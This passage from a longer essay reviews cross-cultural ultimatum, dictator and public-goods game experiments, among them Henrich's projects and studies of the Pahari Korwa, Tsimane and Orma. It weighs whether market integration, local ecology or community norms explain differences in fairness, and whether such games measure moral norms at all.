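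The researchers acknowledged that the rankings were matters of judgement. The fieldworkers ranked the societies before the joint analysis began, but they presumably knew how people had played in their own villages. To test the effect of small errors, the team swapped each pair of neighbouring ranks in turn, and the result barely changed. The published tables also give different cooperation scores for the Shona, 5 in 2004 and 1 in 2005. The regression results are identical in both publications, so one of the tables probably contains a misprint.

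The equation also doesn't show which way the influence runs. Henrich and colleagues assume that economic life shapes how people play, but admit that this could be wrong. People who believe in equal shares often eat in public so that everyone can see the portions. In that case, a norm of sharing would cause their lack of privacy rather than result from it.

The data on individuals are some evidence against the claim that more capable agents converge on the same moral norms. After the researchers controlled for society, none of sex, age, schooling or relative wealth predicted offers across the whole sample. If schooling made people reason better, and better reasoning led to fairer offers, people with more schooling should have offered more. But schooling is a crude measure of how well someone reasons, especially in places where few people get much of it.

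Procedures also varied between sites. Only some experimenters paid people for turning up, and some explained the game to a group while others went from house to house. These differences probably don't account for the main pattern, because Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and the Los Angeles students, and they still offered 26, 34 and 48 per cent respectively. But Henrich recalls in an article for Evonomics that other researchers raised enough doubts for the team to go back and run the experiments again.

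### The second round

Henrich and his co-workers ran the games again with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new, and published the main results in 2010. This time they selected adults at random and followed a common script at every site. They ran the dictator and third-party punishment games as well as the ultimatum game.

Henrich's team took particular care to prevent collusion in the second round. In separate experiments after the first round, some members of the team had seen young activists tell a whole village to split the money equally. Nearly everyone obeyed, and the experimenters discarded the results. In the second round, the team did not tell villagers on the first day of play that there would be a second, and invited the next players only on the morning they were to play or the evening before.

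The most important change was to measure market integration by what households ate, instead of having the researchers line up to rank their societies. The researchers calculated the percentage of calories each household had bought rather than grown, hunted or fished, then averaged the figures over each community because a household's purchases vary a lot from day to day. This measure is narrower than the earlier index, but anyone can check it. The Hadza bought none of their food and the Au 1 per cent, while people in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and in a small town in Missouri bought all of it.

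Offers again rose with market integration in all three games. The researchers predicted each person's offer from the community's market integration and whether the person was Christian or Muslim, controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. In the dictator game, each extra percentage point of calories purchased went with an extra 0.17 percentage points of the sum being offered. The predicted offer is therefore 17 points higher in a community that buys all its food than in one that buys none (0.17 × 100). Belonging to a world religion adds another 6.4 points, for a total of about 23. The table gives the same calculation for each game.

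| Game | Full market integration | World religion | Predicted rise | Actual range of population averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.17 × 100 = 17 | 6.4 | about 23 points | 26 to 47 per cent |
| Ultimatum | 0.098 × 100 = 9.8 | 10.4 | about 20 points | 25 to 51 per cent |
| Third-party punishment | 0.11 × 100 = 11 | 0.45 | about 11 points | 20 to 43 per cent |

For dictator offers, the predicted rise is as large as the gap between the least and most generous populations. But the estimates are not very precise. The 17-point estimate has a standard error of 3.5, so the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 24.

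Market integration alone explains 52 per cent of the variance in the populations' average dictator offers, but the full models, including controls, explain only 8 to 14 per cent of the variance in individual offers. These figures can both be right because offers differ widely within the same village, and averaging removes those differences. Suppose population averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, and individuals typically differ from their own population's average by 20. Differences between populations then make up 36/(36 + 400), or about 8 per cent, of the total variance in offers. Even a perfect explanation of the averages would help little in predicting any one person's offer. If a shared norm sets the average, many people follow it loosely or not at all.

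Education had no clear effect on offers in any of the three games, which matches the first round's result and comes from a better design. This is again evidence for institutions over capability as the explanation, though schooling may be a poor measure of capability.

The result for religion is much weaker than it looks in the table. About 89 per cent of the participants were Christians or Muslims, and most of the rest came from a few populations, including the Hadza. No Hadza participants belonged to a world religion, but they also bought no food and lived in the smallest communities apart from those in Accra, where the researchers had sampled small businesses instead of villages, so it is hard to say which of these things lowered their offers. When Henrich's team compared people only with others on the same continent, in case neighbouring peoples shared a history, the effect of religion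 on offers disappeared but the market effect remained. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in Africa alone, but they call any conclusion about religion "quite tentative". If religion makes no difference, the predicted rises shrink to roughly 17, 10 and 11 points.

### Who punishes

Larger community size predicted more punishment, but greater market integration did not. In a community of 50 people, the model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero, so most people would let a proposer keep everything. In a community of 5,000, the most common minimum is half. The pattern held in both the ultimatum and third-party punishment games, and when communities were compared within continents.

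This is what the team's theory predicts. But most communities in the study were small, and the upper end of the curve depends heavily on the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. They were the only populations whose communities averaged more than 2,000 people. Edwins Gwako studied both, and subtitled his chapter in Ensminger and Henrich's *Experimenting with Social Norms* "Strong Collective Action and High Prosocial Punishment".

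The villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji, who were as generous as American students but rarely punished, fit the same account. About 210 people live in the two villages, Teci and Dalomo. They grow yams and manioc, fish, and buy about a fifth of their calories. At the time, a cargo ship came once a month to take them to the nearest city, one to two days away. Henrich and Henrich found that the most common offer in all three games was exactly half, and that half was the only offer in the ultimatum game that nobody would have refused. So the villagers seem to have had a clear idea of the proper split but to have been unwilling to pay to enforce it on a stranger. In villages this small, concern for reputation may be enough to sustain such a norm.

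The norm might not survive without that pressure. Villagers who moved to a city where nobody knew them might stop sharing equally. But their dictator gifts suggest that they have internalised the norm, so they might continue.

### Norms for dealing with strangers

Henrich's team thinks the games mainly reveal how people believe they should treat strangers. The players handle cash, which most people associate with trade, and they don't know whether the other player is a cousin, a friend or a chief. They can't apply the rules they would use with any of these people, so they fall back on their community's rule for outsiders. Communities that buy most of their food need a fair rule for outsiders more than communities that rarely trade do.

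In Evonomics, Henrich says that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favouring their family and local network over unknown others. He argues that the games measure "market norms", not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. If he is right, a Hadza player who keeps most of the money isn't necessarily less moral than a shopkeeper in Missouri who gives away half. The same societies might rank quite differently in a study of willingness to feed a hungry cousin. So even if offers to strangers converged completely, we could not conclude that the societies had converged on morality in general.

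Two results suggest that people have partly internalised the norms. The effect of markets on offers appears even in the dictator game, where no one can punish a low offer. And in the other two games, the effect did not change when Henrich's team added each population's average willingness to punish to the models. It should have shrunk if people in market societies offered more only because they expected more punishment.

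Daily life might shape play by giving people a general sense of fairness that they apply to everything, or people may ask themselves what familiar situation the game resembles and do what is proper there. The Orma seem to have done the latter in a public goods game (the common-pot game described earlier). They immediately called it "the harambee game", after the collections their villages hold to build schools and roads. The rich are expected to give more in a real harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth made no difference in the ultimatum game, which reminded nobody of a harambee.

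Ken Binmore, the economist whose theory of fairness came up earlier, wrote in a comment on Henrich and colleagues' article that the results fitted game theory very well. On his account, each society has settled on some equilibrium in the repeated dealings of everyday life, and people facing an unfamiliar game begin with the norm it brings to mind. He pointed out that in many games, players drift towards whatever earns them the most as they gain experience. This is a reason to be cautious about results from a single round, though it doesn't explain why first offers vary with markets.

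The experiments also fit the team's wider theory that societies with such norms grew and spread, but they cannot test it because they compare societies at a single point in time. Fair-minded people may also be quicker to take up trade, and testing this would require evidence about what happens when markets arrive.

### Does the spread narrow, or only the average rise?

The results so far concern the average offer, which can rise without societies converging. The team did not directly test whether societies with more developed markets also differ less from one another, but their published figures allow a rough check.

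For the first round, we sort the fifteen societies by aggregate market integration and divide them into three groups of five. For the second, Henrich's graph of average dictator offers shows seven populations that buy less than 30 per cent of their calories and seven that buy more than 60 per cent, with the Maragoli in between. We read the dictator figures in the table from this graph, so they are approximate.

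| Group | Average of the societies' offers | Lowest to highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, ultimatum: five lowest | 34 per cent | 25 to 43 | 18 points |
| First round, ultimatum: middle five | 39 per cent | 26 to 48 | 22 points |
| First round, ultimatum: five highest | 43 per cent | 35 to 57 | 22 points |
| Second round, dictator: under 30 per cent of calories bought | 34 per cent | 26 to 41 | 15 points |
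| Second round, dictator: over 60 per cent of calories bought | 41 per cent | 36 to 47 | 11 points |

In the first round, the average rises but the spread does not narrow. Much of the spread in the top group is due to Lamalera, but there is no good reason to leave it out, since the cooperation scale predicts high offers there. Without Lamalera, the other four societies lie between 35 and 44 per cent. Chance may also have exaggerated the spread, because the two lowest offers in the top group, from the Torguud Mongols and the Kazakhs, come from samples of only ten pairs each.

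The second round looks more like convergence, but most of the narrowing in offers depends on two populations in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga. Both buy little of their food, yet they gave about 41 per cent. Without them, offers from the other five populations at the low end of market integration range from 26 to 35 per cent, a spread of 9 points, which is slightly smaller than the spread at the market end. The team added the Sursurunga to see whether the Au's odd behaviour would turn up elsewhere in New Guinea, so the region is over-represented. The two populations also weaken the evidence that markets raise offers. When the researchers leave out the Au, the share of variance explained by market integration rises from 52 to 71 per cent.

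The samples are also too small to settle the matter. Most populations had about 30 dictators, and Missouri had only 15, so chance alone could scatter the averages by about 4 points. The averages of the seven market populations vary by about that much, so their true averages could be almost identical or several points apart.

Better evidence of narrowing comes from students who played the game before the studies of small-scale societies began. In industrial societies, average ultimatum offers usually fall between 40 and 50 per cent, a much smaller range than in the first round. Adults outside universities in the United States seem to play much as students do. But students in Tokyo and Pittsburgh may resemble each other more than other Japanese and Americans do, because they have passed similar exams and read similar books. And because the students have both long schooling and a market economy,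 their similarity fits the capability and institutional versions equally well.

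## Comparisons within a single society

Experimenters who visit only one village of each people they study can't separate the people's norms from the village's circumstances. Suppose players in a remote river village offer strangers 30 per cent, and players from a different people, in a village beside a mine, offer 45 per cent. The two peoples have different customs, but the mining village is also three times as large, and half its adults arrived in the past five years. Any of these differences might explain the gap between the offers. Running the experiment in many villages of the same people helps, because those villages share a language and a history but differ in size, distance from a market and how many relatives live close together.

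### Villages of the Pahari Korwa

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace ran experiments in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, who forage and farm in central India, and published them in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011). Villagers decided how much money to contribute to a common pot in one task, and made decisions about sharing out salt, which they need and value, in the other. Cooperation differed significantly between villages in both tasks. About 4 per cent of the variance in money contributions was between villages, which Lamba and Mace considered comparable to the 12 per cent of variance in ultimatum offers that was between societies in the first round of Henrich's project.

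They also looked for features of people and villages that predicted cooperation. With money, the predictors were a person's age and how many guests they had invited to a festival, a rough measure of social network size. With salt, the predictors were village size and the number of adult sisters a person had living in the village. People in larger villages cooperated less. Lamba and Mace concluded that demography and ecology explain at least part of the variation, and they doubted that the Korwa had stable norms of cooperation. They argued that if villages of one people can differ this much, differences between peoples are not evidence that groups with better norms outcompeted the rest.

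In *The evolution of fairness* (2013), Lamba and Mace ran the ultimatum game in 21 Korwa villages. They reasoned that if a people shares a norm of fairness, conformity should make its villages play alike. The norm should also coordinate expectations, so responders should demand more where proposers offer more. They found neither pattern.

These results are good evidence against a single Korwa norm for dividing money, but weaker evidence against norms in general. Each village might have its own norm, which would explain the differences between villages. Offers and demands also don't have to match, since people can agree on the proper split without being willing to enforce it, as the villagers on Yasawa seem to do.

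### How much of the variation is local

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied in a short letter, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, and a much longer online version. They first disputed the charge that they had mostly sampled one community per society. By their count, they had visited 58 communities in the first round and 34 in the second. The charge was wrong about the second round, in which 11 of the 16 sites included more than one community. It was closer to the truth about the first round. Henrich and colleagues say that 8 of the 15 first-round sites had several communities, but their table lists only 7, and 28 of the 58 communities were Shona communities in Zimbabwe.

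For their second argument, they calculated how much of the variation among players on each second-round measure lay between sites and how much lay between communities at the same site. The last column adds the remaining share, which is variation among people in the same community.

| Measure | Between sites | Between communities at one site | Between people in one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator offers | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85.0% |
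| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% | 73.5% |
| Third-party game offers | 10.0% | 4.3% | 85.7% |
| Minimum acceptable offer, ultimatum | 29.5% | 1.8% | 68.7% |
| Minimum acceptable offer, third-party | 37.9% | 2.8% | 59.3% |

Lamba and Mace's figure of 4 per cent measures variation between communities of one people, but they compared it with variation between peoples. It belongs in the middle column, where it looks ordinary. Henrich and colleagues also pointed out that the figure for variation between peoples, 12 per cent, is three times as large. They are clearly right on the narrow point that Korwa villages differ less from one another than whole societies do.

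Their table is less decisive on the wider question. No site in the second round had more than four communities, and five sites had only one, so the middle column depends on rather few comparisons. Differences between communities at the same site make up almost a third of all the variation between communities for dictator offers (4.5 out of 15), but only about a ninth for ultimatum offers. More importantly, sites differ in climate, wealth and livelihood as well as in customs, so the first column shows that players at different sites behave differently but can't show that culture is the reason. This was Lamba and Mace's main objection.

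Some of the project's own figures also suggest that local differences can be large. In five Tsimane villages in Bolivia, differences between villages accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in a public goods game, compared with 13 per cent in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues argue from this that public goods games exaggerate differences between villages. By their reasoning, the Korwa figure of 4 per cent would be about 2 per cent in an ultimatum game, a sixth of the 12 per cent between societies. But the Tsimane figure of 13 per cent is about as large as the share between all the societies in the first round. Chance probably inflated it, since only 70 proposers played in the five villages.

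Local differences may be larger still when people share food. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016) reports a game in which 290 Agta foragers in the Philippines chose how much rice to keep for themselves. Differences between camps accounted for about 43 per cent of the variance in their choices. People in the most generous camp kept 27 per cent on average, while everyone in the least generous camp kept everything. People gave away far more in camps with stable membership. This result fits Lamba and Mace's view well, since people who stay together will need one another later and so have a practical reason to share. It is limited evidence, though, about offers of cash to an anonymous partner.

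### Can norms respond to ecology?

Henrich and colleagues objected on theoretical grounds that Lamba and Mace treat norms and ecology as rival explanations. People who share a norm still consider their own losses, their relatives and their reputations, so their behaviour will vary with their circumstances. The norms may also change to suit local conditions.

Henrich and colleagues note that a norm that has adapted to ecology should correlate with ecology between communities but not between individuals in the same community. For example, people in a valley where floods ruin a few fields every year might come to expect neighbours to share grain. If each household simply responds to its own risk, families on high ground should share less than families by the river. If the valley has developed a norm, families on high ground should share too, although they have little to fear from floods.

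Demography and custom are also hard to separate. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* reports games with 720 people in 36 villages in south-western China, which the researchers classified by how commonly women leave their home community. That pattern determines who lives among relatives, so it is a demographic fact, but a rule about where a bride should live is also a norm.

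Henrich and colleagues are right, then, that a link with ecology doesn't refute a cultural explanation. But if norms can either vary with ecology or vary independently of it, neither finding counts against that explanation, and it needs some other test. A. van Hoorn made the related point that researchers should keep the explanation separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain. In their *Reply to van Hoorn* (2012), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues agreed that causes are hard to test. They pointed to studies of migrants, in which the average behaviour or beliefs in a family's country of origin predict those of the migrants' children and grandchildren. If people were only responding to their surroundings, such differences should disappear after a move. But these studies concern trust, fertility and work, not offers in bargaining games.

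Henrich and colleagues' criticism of Lamba and Mace's predictors is more convincing. Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables, and none predicted behaviour in both tasks. If you test 40 irrelevant variables at the usual 5 per cent threshold, you should expect about two to pass by chance. It is also hard to see why having sisters nearby should affect behaviour in the task with salt but not in the one with money.

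In *Social learning in cooperative dilemmas* (2014), Lamba tested whether people copy the majority or whoever does best, as the cultural models assume. In public goods games in 14 Korwa villages, people showed no clear tendency to do either. Whether someone copied depended partly on their own circumstances and partly on their village. The more the majority contributed, the less people conformed and the more they copied high earners. The highest earner in a group is whoever contributed least, so people seem to have conformed less when it would have cost them more money.

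This is a problem for models in which adults maintain a norm by continually copying one another, but less of one if people learn norms in childhood and then keep them. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which children who had watched someone behave generously were more generous themselves, even weeks later and when alone. They also note that some models of norms involve no conformity.

*A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition, not by social policing* (2025) suggests that a traditional norm can survive with little enforcement and also appear in how people play an economic game. It is about the Derung of south-western China, whose households sometimes farm a field together. Of 31 partnerships that divided a harvest, 20 gave each household an equal share, even though the researchers had deliberately looked for exceptions. Equal division between households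 was also the most common choice when the Derung played an ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the Korwa games may not have reminded villagers of any familiar rule, but they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

### Schooling, wages and distance from town

In the first round, the people in a village who dealt with markets most mostly didn't make the highest offers, though one might expect them to if markets teach people to be fair to strangers. Henrich and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who worked for wages offered no more in the ultimatum game than their neighbours did among the Tsimane, Aché, Gnau, Au, Machiguenga and Mapuche. Machiguenga who planted more land with cash crops offered somewhat more, though the result was of borderline significance. Among the Au, people who planted more land with crops for their own use offered more.

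The Orma of Kenya were the clear exception. Those who did any wage work made significantly higher ultimatum offers, though they didn't contribute more in the public goods game. The Orma trade more than most of the other peoples, so wage work may mean something different there. The result could also be due to chance, since seven groups tested at a 5 per cent threshold have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Even if the relation is real, it may exist because employers prefer to hire people who already treat others fairly.

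Schooling made little difference either. It didn't predict ultimatum offers among the Sangu, Orma, Mapuche, Au or Gnau, and among the Tsimane the less educated offered slightly more. These results bear directly on the capability version of the claim, because people in the same society live under much the same institutions. Henrich measured reasoning more directly among the Mapuche, ranking players who had passed the basic test by how well they understood the game's strategy and how well they could do the sums. Neither ranking predicted how they played or how far they were from the group's average. This suggests that better reasoners were no more alike in their offers than worse ones, though the sample was only about 30 pairs. Among the Hadza, women who learned the game faster offered more, but men did not, and the result for women may be due to camp size.

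The Tsimane provide the best test of distance from a market, because their villages lie at varying distances from the town of San Borja, their main source of bought goods and paid work. In the first round, a village's distance from town did not predict its members' ultimatum offers or contributions to a common pot. The best predictor of both was the village a person lived in.

Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*, followed this up with dictator games in nine other Tsimane villages. Average gifts ranged from 28 per cent in Jerusalem to 51 per cent in Chacal. This 23-point gap is as wide as the one between the least and most generous populations in the second round of Henrich's project. But each village had only 20 to 25 dictators, so if individual gifts vary by about 20 points, chance alone would typically spread the nine village averages over about 12 points.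 Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the differences between villages were highly significant and remained so after the researchers controlled for age, sex, schooling, trade, Spanish and need for money.

Neither distance from town nor village size predicted gifts. Other signs of contact with outsiders were, if anything, associated with smaller gifts. After adjustment for other factors, the people most fluent and literate in Spanish gave about 17 points less than those who knew no Spanish, and villages with frequent contact with loggers gave about 7 points less than other villages.

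The villages also had different ideas of what was right. When the researchers asked recipients for the morally correct gift, the average answer was 21 per cent in Tacuaral and 63 per cent in Chacal. Recipients also guessed the most common gift in their village, and in six of the nine villages the guesses matched their own village better than they matched most other villages. But people's views of a fair gift did not explain why some villages gave more than others. Making the gifts public raised the average from 41 to 45 per cent, but gifts within each village did not become more alike, as they should have under a strong norm.

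Gurven and colleagues suspect that the villages may differ in passing "moods" rather than stable norms. Tsimane families often move between villages and have no strong rules about sharing. Only 60 per cent of the players had always lived in the village where they played. But villages also differ outside games. Gurven and colleagues cite a study of gifts and help between households in 37 Tsimane communities, in which differences between villages accounted for 21 per cent of the variation and personal characteristics for 8 per cent.

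### Neighbours who play differently

The Achuar and Quichua share the village of Conambo, but in the ultimatum game the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent. Both groups faced the same prices, forest, experimenter and chance of refusal, so it is hard to see how ecology could explain the gap. The samples were small, at 14 and 15 pairs, but if individual offers vary by about 20 points, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 7 points, compared with the 18 observed.

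Similarly, the Mapuche of Chile have for at least a century lived beside and married non-Mapuche townspeople, whom they call Huinca. In a public goods game, the Mapuche contributed 33 per cent and the Huinca 58, though only 12 people from each group played. These cases support Henrich's side, since two groups can apparently live in the same place and keep different habits of dealing with others.

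But other neighbours play the games similarly despite very different cultures. The Torguud Mongols and the Kazakhs made average offers of 35 and 36 per cent. The Au and the Gnau live in villages 1.5 kilometres apart and cannot understand each other's languages, yet, unusually, both refused generous offers. Francisco Gil-White, who ran the games in Mongolia, suggested that norms there had adapted to the same ecological pressures. That could be right, but the players might also have been responding to those pressures directly.

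In the largest Hadza camp, which was three times the size of the next, the average ultimatum offer was 40 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the four smaller camps. Hadza camps are short-lived and people move freely between them, so a camp has little time to develop a lasting culture of its own. The difference looks like a quick response to local conditions, as Lamba and Mace would predict. However, the Korwa cooperated less over salt in larger villages, so demography doesn't have a consistent effect either.

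### Why a pattern between societies can vanish within them

Suppose three households in each of three villages play the ultimatum game.

| Village | Share of food each household buys | Offer from each household | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0, 10, 20% | 28, 34, 28% | 30% |
| River | 40, 50, 60% | 41, 32, 41% | 38% |
| Road | 80, 90, 100% | 45, 48, 45% | 46% |

Across villages, offers rise by 8 points for every extra 40 points of food bought. Within each village there is no such relation, and the household that buys the most food offers exactly as much as the one that buys the least. This could happen if trade led the whole community to adopt a norm of fair dealing. A farmer in Road who rarely shops would grow up with the same norm as the shopkeeper next door, and one keen trader in Hill would not change what others there expect.

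The same results could have other causes. Traders may have settled in Road because people there were already fair, or a government might have brought both a highway and a courthouse. The lack of a relation within villages is evidence against the idea that buying and selling makes each trader fairer, but markets could still change a community's norms. That effect is harder to test, because 500 players in fifteen societies provide only fifteen observations of a cause that works only on whole societies, and those societies differ in many other ways.

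The samples were also too small to reveal a modest effect, so the failure to find a relation is less informative than it seems. In the second round, offers rose by about 0.1 points for each extra percentage point of food bought. At that rate, a household that buys 40 points more of its food than its neighbour would offer only 4 points more. Offers varied by about 20 points from person to person, so experimenters would need about 200 people in each group for a 4-point gap to be twice its standard error. Most sites had a few dozen proposers.

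The Tsimane result is harder to explain away because it compares whole villages, where a community norm should appear. Perhaps the villages were too similar, since all nine in the later study were within several hours' travel of San Borja. Migration between villages might also make any effect of the market harder to detect. But people in these villages gave different amounts and held different ideas of fairness, and distance from the market explained neither. Markets are therefore not the only thing that can change average gifts by ten or twenty points.

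Such local differences may be smaller in large societies. Henrich and colleagues say that ultimatum offers vary much less between communities in large societies than in some of the smallest ones. Their players in Missouri, for example, behaved much like players in Detroit, Los Angeles and Switzerland. Gurven and colleagues think the Tsimane villages differ partly because no central institution pushes them towards a common rule. If so, states, schools and national markets could make the communities that share them more alike. However, much of the evidence from large societies still comes from students.

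## Whether the games measure moral norms

The comparisons so far assume that an offer in a game reflects a norm. If that assumption is wrong, offers could converge while norms did not. Critics have challenged it on several grounds, but most of their objections undermine only some interpretations of the cross-cultural results.

### What an offer stands for

The philosopher Francesco Guala has called the ultimatum game a "social thermometer" because he thinks experimenters can use it to compare how people in different cultures respond to norms. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) argues that the analogy fails because researchers have never settled what the game measures.

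The first thermometers were crude too, and their makers had only a vague idea of temperature, but they improved the instrument and the idea together over many rounds of correction. Jiménez-Buedo sees little sign of this with the games. Researchers describe the same gift as generosity, altruism, fairness or obedience to a norm, often without defining the word. Some use the game to measure something else. When people in postwar Bosnia played the dictator game, they gave more to members of their own ethnic group, and the experimenters interpreted the difference as ethnic bias.

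The Machiguenga made low offers in the ultimatum game and hardly ever refused them. If the game measures sensitivity to norms, they are less sensitive than students in Los Angeles, a conclusion Jiménez-Buedo thinks is absurd. When Henrich asked the Machiguenga about the game, responders thought they had been unlucky to draw that role, and did not see a low offer as an insult. Jiménez-Buedo argues that they were playing "a different game altogether", because the same rules brought different norms to mind.

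This is a good reason not to rank peoples on a moral scale by their offers. It is a weaker objection to the finding that offers rise with market integration, since a correlation can be real even if nobody can yet explain it. But the correlation is hard to interpret, because equal averages can conceal different behaviour. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) gives detailed figures for the second round of Henrich's project. In the dictator game, Gusii farmers in Kenya gave 33 per cent on average and students at Emory gave 32. But individual Gusii gifts typically differed from the average by only 5 percentage points, compared with 24 among the students. The Gusii seem to have had a common rule of giving about 30 per cent, while the students either had no common rule or often broke it.

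### Changing the options

In the usual dictator game, the meanest thing a player can do is give nothing. Nicholas Bardsley and other experimenters also let dictators take money from the other player, and many did. Smaller changes also matter. Dictators gave more when there was a picture of eyes on the wall, and less when they could hide their choice.

Bardsley concluded that gifts in the usual game are an artefact of the experiment. The experimenter hands someone money, mentions another person and asks for a decision, so the player infers that a good participant gives some of it away. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber offered a different explanation, based on a survey with cash rewards that measured which choices people considered socially appropriate in each version of the game. Players' behaviour followed these judgements in both versions. Keeping everything can look stingy when the player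 could have given some money away, but fairly decent when the player could have taken the other person's money.

If Krupka and Weber are right, the games do reveal norms, but ones specific to each situation. A gift of $30 then reflects what a player thinks the situation calls for, rather than a fixed level of altruism. Dictator gifts also become harder to treat as a purer sign of internalised norms than ultimatum offers, since the same player may give money away under the usual rules and take it when the rules allow taking.

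Players can also reframe a game themselves, as the Orma did when they decided that the common-pot game was a harambee. For this reason, some anthropologists, including Carolyn Lesorogol, describe a game in terms of something familiar. The cross-cultural project used neutral wording everywhere, which kept the script constant but left each community to decide what the game resembled.

How much players give also depends on where the money comes from. Players in the cross-cultural games received a windfall, whereas most food and cash in a village comes from work. Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking, two anthropologists who work with the Tsimane, point out that players in the dictator game give very little when they have had to earn the money first.

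### Giving under observation

In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested how people treat a windfall when they don't know they are being studied. At bus stops in Las Vegas, one member of the team stood nearby, talking on the phone. Another approached someone waiting alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in casino chips he no longer needed. In a second version, he added that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people in these two versions gave away any chips. If even one person in twenty had been inclined to share, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance that all 60 would keep everything.

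A third group knew they were in a study, and people in that group did give. The essay attributes all giving in dictator games to people knowing they are in an experiment.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though. In an online discussion of the essay *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, one reader objected that the man at the bus stop had no special claim to the chips. In a laboratory, both players have come to take part, and the experimenter names one of them as the recipient. At the bus stop, sharing meant walking up to a stranger who was on the phone. The reader proposed a version in which both people ask for the chips and one happens to get them. The result is good evidence that people don't share windfalls with any stranger who happens to be nearby, but weaker evidence that they give in the laboratory only because someone is watching.

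The third group also provides some evidence against the idea that players only want to impress the experimenter. Each player received real chips, six fake ones, and two envelopes marked "keep" and "give". While the researcher's back was turned, the player divided the real chips between the envelopes and added the fakes so that both felt about the same weight. The researcher therefore could not tell how much anyone had given, and a different assistant counted the chips later. Players might still have wanted to please whoever did the counting, or to think well of themselves.

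The cross-cultural project had no such safeguard, because the researcher sat with each player and learned the offer. When Gurven's team made Tsimane gifts public, the average rose by only 4 points, which suggests that neighbours' opinions had little influence. But the researcher knew the gifts in both versions, so the comparison can't show how much the researcher's presence mattered.

Being observed could explain why offers rise with market integration only if people in market societies felt more pressure to give, or had a better idea of what a foreign researcher hopes to see. That is possible, but schooling should also help people guess what a researcher wants, and it had no clear effect on offers. A result from the Tsimane village of Fátima also counts against the idea that players simply wanted to please. Villagers there played the third-party punishment game shortly after a mass at which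 a visiting priest had stressed helping one's neighbour. They gave about 20 per cent, less than other Tsimane villagers gave in similar games.

The essay suggests that the cross-cultural data may show what people in different places think they should do in a study of altruism. That would still be a difference in norms, but it would concern conduct in front of an observer, so it would tell us little about what people do when alone.

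### Games and everyday generosity

If offers reflect a general disposition to be fair or kind, people who make high offers should also share more in daily life. Gurven and Winking tested this in *Collective Action in Action* (2008) by comparing Tsimane villagers' choices in the games with records of their behavior outside them. In the village of Cosincho, the researchers supplied concrete to finish an abandoned well, and the chief asked all 41 eligible men to help dig. Nineteen of them worked at least once. The researchers also recorded who ate whose food, who visited whom, and who served or drank home-brewed beer. In Fátima they recorded contributions to a village feast. Ten of the 85 households helped with it, and members of 34 ate there.

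The games predicted almost none of this. Men who worked on the well offered no more than men who didn't. People who gave more of their food to others did make higher ultimatum offers, and frequent drinkers of other people's beer gave somewhat less in the dictator game, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gurven and Winking ran 20 tests with a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent, so chance should produce about two positive results, which is how many they found.

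The samples were small, with 18 men in the main comparison for the well. Gurven and Winking calculated that they should have found about five positive results if every relationship had been weak (a correlation of 0.2), and about 13 if every one had been moderate (0.4). So we can rule out a strong general link between play and daily life in these villages, but probably not a weak one.

The everyday measures of kindness were also mostly not clearly correlated with one another. The one clear correlation among the 15 pairs was that men from households that served more beer also did more work on the well. This makes the failure of the games less surprising, because if men who work on the well are no more likely than their neighbours to share meat, no single measure could predict both.

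Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, ran a more systematic test in London. Participants came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day they answered 20 questions about past good deeds, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. On the second they played seven games, including dictator and ultimatum games. On the third they did an unrelated task, and on the way out they faced one of five staged chances to give money or help someone. Choices in the games did not significantly explain behaviour in any of the five situations, or the reported good deeds. Of the earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, seven found a correlation between games and behaviour elsewhere, five found none and fourteen had mixed results, but they suspect that researchers and journals prefer to publish positive findings.

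In a later paper, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) partly defend the games. One act of kindness is a poor guide to a person's character, just as one exam question is a poor guide to a student's ability. The researchers therefore tracked people's good deeds for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. Behaviour in the games correlated only weakly with single deeds, but substantially more strongly with many deeds combined.

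This effect can be large. Suppose people's true generosity in games and in life correlates at 0.6, but only a fifth of the variation in a single game or deed reflects that generosity, and the rest is noise. The observed correlation between one game and one deed would be 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. Averaging seven games and 14 deeds for each person would raise it to about 0.42.

Averaging over people helps in a similar way, so researchers could still learn something about a village from games that are poor measures of any one villager. Gurven and Winking accept that group results have sometimes matched what anthropologists know about a culture. The Tsimane, for instance, hardly ever punish low offers in the games and also avoid confrontation in daily life.

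But matches between game results and daily life are easy to find after the fact. In 1999 the Tsimane village of Cachuela made the lowest contributions in a common-pot game, which puzzled the researchers because its members visited each other, worked together and shared food more than people elsewhere. Two years later the village broke up after a violent fight. The low contributions then looked like a sign of hidden distrust, and perhaps they were, but if the village had stayed together, someone could have found a different explanation.

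### Spite, equality and moral ideals

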